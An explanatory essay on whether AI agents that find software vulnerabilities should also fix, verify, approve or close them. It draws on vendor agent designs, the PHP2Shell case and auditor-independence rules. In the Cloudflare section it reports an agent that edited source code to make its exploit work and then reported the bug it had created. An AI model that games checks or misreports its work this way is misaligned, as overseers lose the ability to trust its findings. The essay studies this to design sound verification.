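# Should AI agents that find faults also be allowed to fix them? Separating detection from remediation in software and security operations

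## The steps from finding a fault to closing it

Keeping software secure takes both detection and remediation. Detection uses scanning, testing or monitoring to produce findings, which are recorded claims that a particular fault or intrusion exists. Remediation removes the cause of a finding, usually with a patch, which changes a program's code or settings. Different people have usually done these two jobs. *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* is a guide from CERT/CC, the centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates the handling of software faults. In the guide, a finder discovers the fault, the software's vendor prepares the patch, the person who reported the fault confirms that the patch works, and whoever runs the software installs it.

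AI agents can now do all of these jobs, and many products let one agent do several, which raises the question of which jobs one agent may safely combine. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Cyber Security Centre, 2026) defines an AI agent as a language model joined to tools, data sources, memory and a way of planning. The model chooses the next action, a tool such as a code editor or a terminal carries it out, and credentials (the keys and tokens that the owner issues) determine which systems will accept it. People set the goals and permissions. A separate notice from the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026) explains that an agent can act where a chat system would only advise.

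Speed is the main reason to combine detection and remediation. *Demystifying AI Exploits* (Czarniak, 2026) reports that in cases handled by Mandiant, Google's security consultancy, attackers exploit a flaw on average seven days before any patch for it exists (a mean "time-to-exploit" of minus seven days). Every handover from one person to another adds to that exposure.

Separation of duties, an old principle that auditors have developed furthest, is an argument against combining detection and remediation. It means dividing a sensitive process so that no one party can complete it alone. *SoD*, a glossary entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives the example of payroll, where the person who authorises a paycheck should not also be able to prepare it. The usual purpose is to stop fraud, since a thief would need an accomplice. But the Missouri Office of Administration's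 *Separation of Duties* also lists fewer errors as a benefit, which applies even to an agent with no bad intent.

### One fault, eight steps

Suppose a web service lets customers upload photographs of up to 10 megabytes. The code reads the length that the customer's browser declares at the start of a request, and rejects the request if that length is over 10 megabytes. But HTTP also allows requests that declare no length and send the file in pieces. These requests pass the check whatever their size, and a few very large ones exhaust the server's memory and stop the service. Getting from this fault to a closed record takes eight steps.

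| Step | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Code, logs or the running service | A finding: uploads can exceed the limit |
| Confirm | The finding | A demonstration of the fault, or a dismissal |
| Diagnose | The finding and the demonstration | An account of the cause |
| Draft | The account of the cause | A patch |
| Verify | The patch and a set of tests | A verdict, with evidence |
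| Approve | The patch and the evidence | Permission to put the change into use, or a refusal |
| Deploy | The approved patch | Servers running the changed code |
| Close | Evidence that the servers run it | A finding marked as resolved |

Detection can miss a fault, in which case nobody is told about it. It can also raise a false alarm, which looks like any other finding to the next person and wastes their time.

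Whoever confirms the finding tries to build a proof of concept (PoC), an input that triggers the fault to show that it is real. In this case, the PoC is a request that declares no length and carries two gigabytes of data. If the test machine sits behind a gateway that refuses such requests, the PoC fails and the finding is recorded as a false alarm, even though the live service has no such gateway. To anyone who reads the record later, it looks like an ordinary dismissal.

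In this example, a mistake in diagnosis can go unnoticed. The narrow diagnosis is that the service accepts requests with no declared length. The broader one is that it trusts the length the client declares when it should count the bytes that arrive. Either diagnosis explains the PoC and is clear enough to write a patch from. A patch based on the narrow diagnosis refuses requests without a declared length, which stops the PoC. But a request that declares one kilobyte and delivers two gigabytes may still get through if a gateway in front of the service passes on the declared figure unchecked. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls this mistake "patch the exploit", where the fix blocks one route to the fault but leaves the root cause in place. A patch based on the broader diagnosis counts bytes and stops at the limit, whatever length the request declares.

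Something similar happened to Hono, a framework for building web applications, whose limit on request size could still be bypassed in another way after each of two fixes. NVD's *CVE-2025-59139*, a September 2025 entry in the US National Vulnerability Database, reports that the limit failed when a request carried both a declared length and a signal that its body would come in pieces. Many servers reject such malformed requests, so the practical effect depended on where the application ran. OSV's *CVE-2026-44456* (2026), published in May in a database of faults in open-source software, reports that the limit did not reliably hold for requests with no usable declared length. A month later, NVD's *CVE-2026-54288* (2026) described a third way around the limit, on Amazon's Lambda hosting service, where a client could declare a tiny length and send a much larger body.

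Verification means checking that a fix removes the fault and leaves intended behaviour unchanged. The narrow patch fails on both counts if the company's phone app streams photographs without declaring a length, because the app can no longer upload anything. But a verifier who reruns the PoC and a test suite that never imitates the phone app will see only passes. CSET notes that a failed exploit is some evidence that a patch works, but does not prove that the software is secure. The approver cannot tell from the passes how thorough the tests were.

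Approval is the decision that a change may go into use. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) describes an agent that finds a flaw, writes the patch, updates the tests and opens a pull request, a proposed change that waits for someone to accept it. The human reviewer then has to judge whether the patch addresses the flaw, whether it alters security-sensitive behaviour elsewhere, whether the new tests are meaningful or merely confirm themselves, whether the agent's explanation matches the code, and who is responsible for the remaining uncertainty. A single approval covers all of these judgments, and it looks the same in the record whether the reviewer glanced at the patch or spent an hour reading it, so whoever deploys the patch can't tell how careful the review was.

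Deploying a fix can also introduce errors. *Guide to Enterprise Patch Management Planning* (Souppaya and Scarfone, 2022) notes that some patches take effect only after a restart or a change of settings, and that installing a patch can alter existing security settings and create a new vulnerability. Suppose the upload service runs on six servers. The deployment tool copies the new code to all six and reports success, but one server never restarts and keeps running the old code.

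Closure means marking the finding as resolved, after which nobody looks at it again. Souppaya and Scarfone recommend first confirming that the patch is installed and has taken effect, which is a different check from verifying that the patch is correct. They also recommend monitoring afterwards, because restoring a backup can bring the unpatched version back. A verifier and an approver can still catch a faulty patch, but closure is the last of the eight steps, so no later step can catch a mistaken closure.

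### Four meanings of "separate"

A company that gives these steps to "separate" agents may mean that the agents have different tasks, that the second agent starts with a fresh context and hasn't seen the first agent's reasoning, that it runs on a different model, or that it has different permissions.

Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, the documentation for helper agents in its coding tool Claude Code, shows that a helper can have its own task and context but share the main agent's model and tools. Each helper gets its own instructions and its own context window, the text that the model has before it as it works, but it uses the main agent's model and tools unless the developer changes those settings. So a helper that a developer names "reviewer" and otherwise leaves alone runs on the same model as the agent that wrote the code, and can edit the code under review. The developer can restrict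 it to reading, but turning on its long-term memory also enables the tools for writing and editing files, so that it can keep notes.

Agents can have different tasks, and even different permissions, without looking at the problem independently. In *EviRepair* (2026), a system of several agents that repairs security faults, the reviewing agent may not change the production code. It is instructed to prefer checking the patch against the existing analysis over developing a new account of the threat. This keeps the review thorough and focused, but in the upload case, if the analysis blamed missing lengths, the reviewer would confirm that the service now refuses missing lengths and might not question whether they caused the fault. Tasks are often divided for practical reasons that have little to do with independence. *A Systematic Study of LLM-Based Architectures for Automated Patching* (2026)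 describes one design with separate agents for diagnosis, strategy, patch writing and validation. The paper's reasons for separating them are that a written diagnosis prevents premature patches and that an agent that must both reason and produce clean edits makes more formatting mistakes.

A second copy of the same model, given just the specification and the code, differs from the first agent only in its context, but it might still check what happens when the declared length is false. A model from another company differs more, but if it reads the first agent's explanation along with the patch, it could accept the narrow diagnosis because the explanation is persuasive.

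*Who Verifies the Builder?* (Sion and April, 2026) tried to separate the effect of a fresh context from the effect of a different model. An agent built on Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrote programs for three small services and tests for each. Verifiers that had not seen the agent's conversation then wrote their own tests, and Sion and April counted how many of 46 planted faults each set of tests caught. Over five runs, the builder's tests caught 85.1 per cent on average. A verifier on the same model caught 95.4 per cent, while one on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 caught the same share as the builder.

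A fresh context therefore looks more useful here than a different model, though the evidence is limited. The same-model verifier and the builder did equally well on 34 of the 46 faults, so the comparison depends on the other 12. The verifier also spent computation on testing that the builder did not, which may explain some of the gain. With only one pair of models, the effect of using a different model can't be separated from the effect of using a weaker one. The builder's programs were also correct in every run; it had handled subtle interactions properly but failed to test them. The experiment is therefore evidence about thin tests, and offers little evidence about a shared misunderstanding such as the narrow diagnosis of the upload fault. The extra tests also had a drawback. Even after the experimenters corrected for a defect in their test harness, the same-model verifier's tests would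 have blocked a correct program in 8 of 15 runs, while the GPT-5.5 verifier's tests would have blocked none.

Unlike the other three, permissions apply regardless of what the model concludes. *ContextNest* (2026), a system for controlling the documents that agents rely on, has a mode in which the author of a version cannot publish it. The API that programs use to change a document's status enforces this rule, so a faulty or malicious user interface cannot bypass it. But two accounts running the same model with the same notes would satisfy the rule. GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* describes a comparable rule for GitHub's own agent. When a project requires approvals, approval from the person Copilot asks for a review does not count, so someone else must approve.

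Administrators can also change some permissions through a setting. By default, GitHub treats Copilot like an outside contributor, so a person must start the automated jobs that test its changes, since those jobs may hold access tokens and secrets. In March, GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) announced that administrators can now remove this requirement. Sion and April would add to the list of permissions the power to start, configure or stop the verifier, which they think the builder should never have.

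### Powers that one agent might combine

Four pairs of powers come up repeatedly. Combining the two powers in a pair saves a handover but hides a kind of mistake that differs from pair to pair. Measurement is the only way to find out how often those mistakes happen and whether the time saved is worth them.

**Find and draft.** There is a good argument for giving both steps to one agent. CSET observes that tracing a fault to its root cause is much the same work as preparing a sound patch, so the agent that found the upload fault may be best placed to repair it. The danger is that the agent's first idea of the fault shapes all its later work. An agent that repairs as it goes may also leave no record of the fault. If the same length check guards the page where customers upload invoices, nothing would then prompt anyone to look there.

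Having one agent both draft and verify a fix is productive because a failed test tells the agent what to change in its next attempt. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (2026), a survey, cites PatchAgent, which locates faults, writes patches and runs tests in a single loop, and which repaired over 90 per cent of 178 real vulnerabilities. But a case that the agent did not think of can go unnoticed, because it is missing from both the patch and the tests. Sion and April's remedy is a rule they call "verify, do not repair". The verifier sends back an input that breaks the program and the behaviour it observed, but never a fix, because a verifier that repairs has become a second builder.

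**Draft and approve.** Since September 2026, administrators have been able to let an AI reviewer's approval count toward the number a project requires, according to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026). The feature is off by default, and administrators can limit it to certain files. If the same agent drafts and approves a fix, the change can satisfy the approval rule even though no other party has accepted the risk. The fix can also include extra changes. For example, a patch that corrects the byte count might also raise the limit to 100 megabytes to make a failing test pass.

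**Deploy and close.** A separate closer would run the proof-of-concept exploit against each of the six servers and find the one that is still vulnerable because it never restarted. An agent that can both deploy the fix and close the finding can close it based on its own deployment's report of success, without running that test.

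## Systems in which AI both finds and fixes, and the time they save

The practical case for letting one system both find and fix faults starts with the backlog of known faults that nobody has fixed. In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, in which about 50 partners search their own software with Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had not released to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from May, reports that the partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity. Several told Anthropic that they were finding bugs over ten times as fast as before. Anthropic had also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself and reported 530 serious bugs to their maintainers. The maintainers, many of whom are volunteers, had patched 75. A serious bug took two weeks on average to patch.

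False alarms explain little of this gap. Outside security firms, with some help from Anthropic, checked 1,752 of the bugs the model had rated serious. They confirmed 1,587 as real and 1,094 as serious.

Anthropic gave three reasons for the small number of patches. Maintainers normally have 90 days before the details of a bug become public, and much of that time remained. Some projects patch without publishing an advisory, so Anthropic was probably missing some fixes. Maintainers were also overloaded. They were already handling a large number of poor AI-written bug reports, and some asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to design patches.

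Companies that used one tool to find and fix vulnerabilities in their own code worked faster than open-source projects. Claude Security scans a company's code and proposes fixes, and customers used it to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities in the three weeks after its launch. Anthropic gave no severities for these, so they may include many easy ones. It attributed the difference in speed largely to ownership. A company can change its own code when it likes, whereas an open-source fix usually has to go through a volunteer and a disclosure process.

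The security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) distrusted the figures. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, he called it weird that almost none of the bugs had patches, suspected something "fishy" about the data, and objected that Anthropic was asking for trust while withholding the details. A check at about that time by VulnCheck, a company that tracks vulnerabilities, partly supported his complaint. Nearly three weeks after Anthropic launched a public dashboard of its findings, VulnCheck could see only 27 fixed vulnerabilities on it, although Anthropic had announced 88 advisories.

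The dashboard now names many more. It also lists a cryptographic hash, or short fingerprint, of each finding's details. When Anthropic publishes a finding, anyone can recompute the hash to confirm that the text hasn't changed since Anthropic recorded it. Outsiders still can't examine the secret findings.

### The backlog since May

By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 bugs of all severities and maintainers had patched 97, according to the dashboard's first totals, which Coopersmith (2026) copied to a mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. By 2 November, Anthropic had reported 5,087 bugs and knew of patches for 629 (Anthropic, 2026). The patched share had doubled from 6 to 12 per cent, but the number of reported bugs without a known patch had tripled from about 1,500 to nearly 4,500.

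The 90-day window no longer explains much of this. Even if all 629 patches were for bugs that Anthropic had reported by 22 May, only 39 per cent of those bugs would have been patched more than five months later. The true maximum may be somewhat higher because many reports turned out to be duplicates, which Anthropic has stopped counting (*About this dashboard*, 2026). Quiet patches would raise it too.

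Findings also queue before they reach a maintainer. By November, outside firms had confirmed 6,009 findings as real but had sent only 1,862 of them to maintainers. Some of the others were already known bugs, and Anthropic says that it and the firms lacked the capacity to report many of the rest. Anthropic sent another 3,225 findings straight to maintainers without the outside check, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for them.

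A system that attached a sound patch to every finding would help with the work maintainers wanted more time for. They would still have to read the patch, but they wouldn't have to design it. But an unsound patch would give overworked maintainers one more thing to examine.

### What a negative time-to-exploit means

A negative time-to-exploit means attackers struck before the patch came out. Mandiant's figure of minus seven days, which Czarniak takes from the firm's annual report, is a mean, so a few very early attacks can pull it down. If attackers exploit one flaw 30 days before its patch and two others four and five days after theirs, the mean is minus seven, even though two of the three patches came out before the attacks. Flaws that nobody exploits have no time-to-exploit, so the figure doesn't measure how many flaws attackers ignore.

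A negative figure changes where speed is useful. Installing a patch quickly is most urgent when attackers wait for it and work backwards to the flaw. If they already know of the flaw, users have nothing to install until somebody writes a patch, so each day between the defenders' discovery and the patch adds to the exposure. An agent that drafts a patch as soon as it finds a flaw shortens this period. It can't recover the time before any defender knew of the flaw, and somebody still has to install the patch.

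### Who does each step

Products advertised as both finding and fixing faults divide the work in different ways. In three systems whose makers describe the steps, a person approves the change, but the same component drafts and tests the fix.

| System | Finds the fault | Confirms it | Drafts the fix | Tests the fix | Approves it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz with CodeMender | A fuzzer | The fuzzer, through a crash | CodeMender | CodeMender | Google engineers during the beta, then the maintainer |
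| Cloudflare | A Hunter agent | A Validator agent, then a judging agent on another model | The Hunter, then a Fixer agent | The Fixer | A person |
| Harness | A scanning agent | A Triage Agent | A Remediation Agent | The Remediation Agent | A developer |

OSS-Fuzz is a free Google service that has searched open-source software for bugs since 2016. It runs fuzzers, which feed a program generated inputs until something breaks. *From Finding to Fixing* (Kilian and Ingram, 2026) describes how Google has connected OSS-Fuzz to CodeMender, an agent from Google DeepMind. OSS-Fuzz sends CodeMender the details of a crash and the relevant source code. CodeMender explores several explanations in parallel, settles on a root cause and writes a patch. It then checks that the patched program compiles, no longer crashes and still passes its functional tests.

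Google engineers review each patch before a maintainer sees it, but Kilian and Ingram describe this review as a temporary measure for the beta phase. If Google drops the review, the maintainer may be the first person to read the patch.

The service so far covers only memory-safety bugs in C and C++, where a crash shows that the bug is real. Czarniak says more broadly that agents do well when a test has such a clear outcome. They do worse with faults in business logic or in the rules on who may see what. If an attack on one of those fails, the agent can't reliably tell whether the fault is imaginary or the attack was badly built.

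Cloudflare, which runs a large network that carries traffic for websites, checks its findings more elaborately. Its *Build your own vulnerability harness* (2026) describes its harness, the software that assigns tasks to agents and stores their results. A Hunter agent looks for one class of attack. To file a finding, it must state who the attacker is and what boundary the attack crosses. It must also supply a proof of concept, written as a test that runs on the original code, and a proposed patch. A Validator agent then tries to disprove the finding, but cannot file findings of its own.

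Cloudflare has good reason for these rules. It found that an agent will sometimes edit the source code to make its exploit work and then report the bug it created. Cloudflare also warns that a Hunter allowed to "grade its own homework" would confidently validate everything. Of 20,799 raw candidates, about 12,057 survived the first stage, so an agent that went directly from each candidate to a repair would have written thousands of patches for faults that were imaginary, duplicated or unproven.

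Surviving findings go to a second system, which runs on a different model. One agent merges duplicates, another judges whether an attacker could reach the fault in production, and a Fixer prepares the change. The Fixer rewrites the Hunter's patch and test to suit the project's style, then runs the test, which should fail on the original code and pass on the patched code. If the test still fails after the patch, the system blocks the change. A person must review every change before it merges.

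So two agents, running on different models, challenge the claim that a fault exists, but no agent is assigned to disprove the fix. The Hunter that proposes the patch also writes the test for it, and the Fixer can rewrite both. A Hunter that misdiagnosed the upload fault would therefore write a test that the narrow patch passes. The Fixer runs on a different model from the Hunter, so it might notice the mistake while rewriting the patch. Otherwise the human reviewer would have to catch it.

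The company Harness, too, stops separating roles once a finding becomes a patch. SC Media's *Harness launches AI agents to find and fix software vulnerabilities* (2026) describes three agents. One finds vulnerabilities, another picks out those that attackers could exploit, and a third both drafts and validates the fixes, which a developer then approves. Harness aims to cut the time from discovery to deployed fix from weeks to hours, but SC Media gives no measurements of whether it has. Claude Security also finds faults and proposes fixes, but Anthropic did not state in its May update who checks or approves them.

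### Where the time goes

Cloudflare has published timings for a typical project of about 30,000 lines of code. Its agents spend three to four hours producing about 100 findings, and another three hours reducing them to 80 distinct bugs. The Fixer then takes about five minutes per bug. The system has opened a pull request for each bug within roughly 14 hours of the start.

The ten or so most urgent fixes then take five days to reach production, and the remainder take 15 to 20 days. The agents' work therefore takes up about a tenth of the total time for an urgent bug and under a twentieth for the others. Human review and gradual release take up most of the remaining time. Cloudflare spreads the releases out because putting 80 patches into production at once would break things.

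These timings support the case for automated drafting. Five minutes is far less than the two weeks that a serious open-source bug takes, although the two weeks include review and the maintainer's other work. The timings also suggest that a company can get most of the time saved by joining detection to drafting while still leaving approval to a person. Cutting the remaining days would mean reviewing less or releasing faster, and the time saved would have to justify the damage that a wrong change could do. Cloudflare's figures come from its own benchmark, with no comparison group of human-written patches, so the exact proportions may not apply to other companies.

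### Separate checks for findings and for fixes

The same imbalance appears in open-source tools. *Comparing Open-Source AI Code Security Harnesses* (2026), published by Semgrep, which sells code scanners, examines how several of them work. Almost every tool that combines a language model with conventional code analysis finds faults and validates them in separate steps, and many use a different model for each. Tools that look for faults by crashing a program tend to use one model for both, presumably because a crash is already strong evidence of a fault.

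Fewer of the tools write patches, and those that do check them in different ways. Visa's tool has a panel of agents score each proposed fix without running any code. By default it uses one Claude model for detection and another for both repair and validation, so fixes are checked less independently than findings. A tool for C and C++ that Anthropic first released is stricter. It checks that the patched program compiles, that the PoC no longer works, that the tests pass, and finally that the program survives a fresh attack. This last check is the most similar to the hostile examination that findings routinely get. These details come from summaries that Semgrep had a language model write, so they are less certain than Semgrep's general comparison.

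The comparison includes too few tools that write patches to establish how often developers validate fixes separately. It does suggest that they put more effort into validating findings separately. One likely reason is that a false finding annoys somebody the same day, while a wrong fix that passes its tests can go unnoticed for months.

### Does the finder fix better?

Joining the two jobs may also produce better fixes. If diagnosis and repair overlap as much as CSET thinks, a separate fixer must either repeat the diagnosis or rely on a summary that leaves things out. The agent that found the upload fault may have noticed that a gateway passes on the declared length unchecked. If the agent mentions only requests that declare no length in its report, a fixer relying on that report will probably write the narrow patch.

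The argument assumes that the agent that found a bug still understands it when it starts the repair. Cloudflare's early experience casts doubt on that. The first version of its audit system ran a whole audit in one session, and after about an hour the context window filled up and the model lost track of bugs it had already found. Cloudflare now saves each finding to a database as it arrives and keeps every agent's context window less than a quarter full. In a long search, a written record may therefore preserve more than the finder's own context.

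Cloudflare's design also suggests a way to keep most of the benefit. The Hunter drafts a patch when it files the finding, while the details are still in its context, and hands over the patch, the PoC and a description of the threat. This gives later agents much of what the Hunter worked out without giving the Hunter any say in whether its patch is applied.

OSS-Fuzz is at the other extreme, since a fuzzer doesn't understand the faults it finds and so no understanding is lost when CodeMender takes over. CodeMender has to work out the cause from the crash and the source code. If it does this reliably, the finder's understanding matters little, at least for memory bugs. But Kilian and Ingram give no success rate, so we can't tell from their account whether it does.

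The contrast between Claude Security's 2,100 patches and the 75 for open-source bugs cannot show this either. The two groups differ in who owns the code, who writes the patches, which model did the searching and possibly how serious the bugs are. A fair test would take one set of faults and have the same model patch some in the session where it found them and others in a new session, working from a written finding and a proof of concept. Comparing how many patches in each group were correct would show how much is lost in a good hand-over.

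### The PHP fixes of October 2026

PHP, the programming language behind some 70 per cent of websites, recently had two critical flaws that were found and fixed by different people. On 21 October its developers released emergency fixes for the flaws, which became known as PHP2Shell. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) explains the main one. If a request reached its memory limit at the wrong moment, PHP could leave half-built data behind and later treat it as valid. An attacker who controlled the timing could run code on the server without logging in.

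Outside researchers discovered how dangerous this was. The security firm Calif and OpenAI each reported the underlying fault on 11 August, and another firm, Wiz, reported a further route of attack on 24 August. PHP's own developers did the repair. AI helps them validate and group reports, but according to the PHP Foundation "a person makes every call and works on every patch".

Daubois (2026), in *What the PHP2Shell rumors got wrong, from inside the PHP security team*, gives the dates of the later steps.

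| Date in 2026 | Step | Days since the first reports |
|---|---|---|
| 11 August | Calif and OpenAI report the fault | 0 |
| 25 September | Developers open the proposed fix | 45 |
| 18 October | Developers finish the fix | 68 |
| 20 October | Word leaks | 70 |
| 21 October | Developers release the fix, a day early | 71 |

Separating finders from fixers does not seem to fully explain the 45 days between the reports and a proposed fix, because the flaw's history goes back further. In 2024 a PHP core developer noticed the first signs of it while repairing another fault. The security team drafted several competing fixes, but some would have broken existing programs, some opened new ways to crash a server, and some required changes to many extensions that other people maintain. The team decided by consensus and could not agree. Nobody had yet shown that an attacker could use the flaw, the few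 developers with the right knowledge were busy, and the work stalled and restarted for months. The PHP Foundation calls the delay a structural failure.

In 2024 the finder and the fixers belonged to the same group and knew the code well, but the repair still stalled. The team already had drafts and needed a decision, so a faster way of writing patches would have given it another one to disagree about. The outside reports in August helped to force a decision by proving that attackers could take over a server, and the repair then became the Foundation's top priority. It was still a large job, and the final fix touched 390 files because code throughout PHP had relied on the old behaviour when memory ran out.

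The secret held for ten weeks, then leaked in several places on the same day. Daubois lists an anonymous post on the forum Hacker News, screenshots of an exploit tool, and a public confirmation from the security firm watchTowr. *PHP Foundation Says Chainguard Broke Security Embargo Ahead of Emergency Patches* (Gooding, 2026) reports the Foundation's accusation against Chainguard, a company that supplies software packages. Chainguard's chief executive replied that reports of attacks had justified shipping the fixes early. Barnes (2026), in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*, rejects this defence because he thinks the reports do not hold up.

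Other accounts put the first attacks before the release. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, dates the first attempts to 17 October, four days before the patches. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) says Amazon recorded one attempt, also four days before the patches. If these accounts are right, the flaw had a time-to-exploit of minus four days.

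The damage seems to have been smaller than people feared. Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, reports that companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline on the day of the release. Arghire describes mass activity soon after the patches came out, whereas SC Media UK ran the headline *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*. The two may be counting different things, since attackers often probe many more servers than they break into. By the end of the month, Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over*, judged that a wave of mass hacks had largely been averted.

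If a single system had found and repaired the flaw, fewer people might have had to keep the secret, and for less time. But the leak came two days after the developers had finished the fix, when it still had to be installed on other people's servers.

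## Why auditors may not check their own work

In most of the systems that both find and fix faults, the component that writes a fix also tests it. Accountants have long faced a similar choice. An audit firm that has spent months examining a client's books often knows best how to fix the problems it finds, and letting it do so would save the client time and money. The profession's rules forbid much of this work but allow some of it, and the exceptions are as useful as the prohibitions for deciding which tasks an AI agent may combine.

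### The self-review threat

The *Handbook of International Code of Ethics for Professional Accountants* (2025), from the International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants (IESBA), defines a self-review threat as the risk that accountants will not properly evaluate an earlier judgment or work on which their current work relies. The earlier work may be their own or a colleague's at the same firm. The definition does not require dishonesty or a financial motive. The code lists financial motives separately, as a self-interest threat.

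Before a firm takes on extra work for a client that it audits, it must ask whether the results could feed into the client's accounts, or into the controls that keep those accounts accurate, and whether the audit team will then evaluate or rely on the work. Suppose the firm builds the software that records a shop's sales. Both answers are yes, because the sales figures go into the accounts and the auditors must decide whether to trust them. If the firm repairs the shop's photo-upload service instead, both answers are probably no. The code lists work on cybersecurity systems as a source of the threat only where those systems affect the accounts or the financial controls.

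For "public interest entities", mainly listed companies, banks and insurers, IESBA holds that no safeguard can reduce a self-review threat to an acceptable level, so the firm must refuse any work that might create one. For other clients, the firm can often go ahead with safeguards, such as giving the job to people outside the audit team or asking an uninvolved colleague to review it. The nearest equivalent to these safeguards among AI agents is a second agent that runs on the same model with a fresh context.

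However, the code lets even a bank's auditor propose corrections to the accounts and improvements to financial controls when the need for them comes up during the audit, as long as the auditor leaves management's decisions to management. When a firm does internal audit work for a client, the client must decide which recommendations to adopt and must manage the changes itself. Of the eight steps from detection to closure, an auditor may find a fault, diagnose it and suggest a fix, but the client approves the fix and puts it into use.

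IESBA presents this permission as an exception to its ban, which amounts to accepting some self-review, because the auditor who proposes a correction will later give an opinion on accounts that contain it. Presumably a rule that stopped auditors from explaining how to correct an error would do more harm than good.

The code is also less strict when someone outside the firm will check the work. Preparing a client's tax return does not usually create a self-review threat, partly because the tax authority can review the return. Valuing an asset for tax purposes creates no such threat if the assumptions come from law or are widely accepted. The code is stricter about tasks that depend more on the firm's own judgment. By the same reasoning, self-review is safer for a memory bug that crashes a program, since anyone can rerun the crash, than for a rule about which customers may see which records.

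### Enron and the American rules

The strictest American rules followed the collapse of Enron, an energy company that had hidden debts in partnerships outside its accounts. In 2000, Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and about $27 million for other work. Andersen had also done internal audit work for Enron. Its staff destroyed Enron documents while the company was coming under investigation. LIMSWiki's *Sarbanes–Oxley Act* lists Enron among the scandals that led Congress to pass the act in July 2002.

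Section 201 of U.S. Congress' *Public Law 107–204* (2002) prohibits an accounting firm from providing certain services to a listed company while auditing it. The banned services include bookkeeping, designing or installing financial information systems, running the client's internal audit and performing management functions. The firm may provide other services, including tax work, if the client's audit committee approves them in advance. The ban covers the whole firm, so the firm cannot comply by giving the work to a separate consulting department.

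Rule 2-01 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, requires auditors to be independent "both in fact and in appearance" (Code of Federal Regulations, *Qualifications of accountants*, 2021). An impartial auditor can therefore still break the rule if the arrangement would make a reasonable investor doubt that impartiality. LexBlog explains that the services the rule bans would have auditors audit their own work. The rule allows a firm to design a financial system if it is reasonable to conclude that the audit will not cover the results. Like the IESBA test, this exception depends on whether the same firm will later judge the work.

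American regulators are still adjusting these rules. The SEC's *Qualifications of Accountants* made amendments, effective in June 2021, that were meant to focus the rules on the relationships and services most likely to threaten objectivity. The SEC's chief accountant, Kurt Hohl, is now leading another review. Bloomberg Law's *Auditor Ethics Guidance Ready for a Refresh, SEC Official Says* (2026) reports his view that the national audit board could revise or rescind its own, older ethics rules. Thomson Reuters' *SEC Chief Accountant Hohl Dispels Rumors of Weakening Auditor Independence Rules* (2026) reports that in June he denied that the SEC was trying to weaken its standards.

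### Internal audit and security assessment

Internal auditors work for the organisation they examine, so they can't be independent of it in the way Andersen should have been of Enron. Their rules are looser and more closely fit the situation of a company that runs AI agents on its own code. The Institute of Internal Auditors' *Global Internal Audit Standards* (2024) define self-review bias as a lack of critical perspective on one's own work, which may lead a reviewer to overlook mistakes.

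Internal auditors must not assess activities they used to be responsible for. If an auditor ran the payroll system, then under the standards the auditor's objectivity about payroll is presumed to be impaired for 12 months afterwards. An auditor who only gave advice has no automatic waiting period, but the head of internal audit must confirm that the advice does not impair objectivity, and must choose staff for the later assessment with objectivity in mind.

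Usually, auditors report a weakness and recommend a repair, managers carry it out, and the auditors return to confirm that it is in place. This works well for catching repairs that were never made, but less well for catching mistaken recommendations. If an internal auditor recommends the narrow patch for the upload service, that auditor can later check that the developers installed it, but is badly placed to notice that the diagnosis was wrong.

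NIST brings both ideas to computer security in Special Publication 800-53, its catalogue of security controls. Control AC-5, on separation of duties, requires an organisation to identify the duties that different individuals should hold and to set access permissions to match. For example, the people who manage access to a system should not also manage its audit functions. Control CA-2(1) requires independent assessors to test whether security controls work. They may come from inside the organisation, but they should have no stake in building or running the system and should not assess their own work. NIST includes both controls in its baselines for systems whose failure would do moderate or severe harm, but not in its baseline for low-impact systems.

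AC-5 refers to individuals, so an organisation that uses agents must decide whether two agents on the same model count as two individuals. Giving each agent its own account and permissions would satisfy AC-5's access requirement, but would do much less to provide the impartial judgment that CA-2(1) requires.

### Do independence rules improve audits?

Nobody can observe an auditor's independence directly, so researchers look for its effects. One common measure is the going-concern opinion, in which an auditor warns that a company may not survive the coming year. Managers dislike these warnings, and an auditor who wanted to please a client might issue fewer of them. An SEC rule that took effect in February 2001 made most public companies disclose information about their auditors' other services, which gave researchers far more data.

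Before the Act, research found little evidence that fees made auditors lenient. In a statement to the SEC (2000), one researcher reported that dependence on large clients did not make auditors less objective. The biggest firms' local offices gave their larger clients less freedom in some accounting choices and were more likely to issue going-concern reports on them.

In the best-known study of non-audit work, *Do Non–Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence*, DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002) reached a similar result. They found no significant association between how much auditors earned from other services and how likely they were to issue going-concern opinions. The result held when they examined unexpectedly high fees, and when they allowed for fees and opinions influencing each other. They suggested that auditors' fear of lawsuits and lost reputation outweighs whatever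 they could gain by being lenient.

*Audit fees, nonaudit fees, and auditor reporting on stressed companies* also found no link between non-audit fees and auditors' opinions. Companies that paid higher audit fees were more likely to receive a warning. This is the opposite of what one would expect if fees discouraged warnings, although risky companies may pay more because they need more auditing.

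These studies test whether money makes auditors lenient. *Auditor Independence, Non-Audit Services, and Restatements* (Kinney, Palmrose and Scholz, 2004) came closer to testing self-review. It used detailed fee records from 1995 to 2000, before the ban, to compare companies that had restated their accounts (corrected figures already published) with similar companies that had not. If auditors were overlooking faults in systems they had designed, companies that bought such systems from their auditors should have restated more often. The study found no significant link between restatements and either the design of financial systems or internal audit work, but it found some association with a mixed group of unspecified services.

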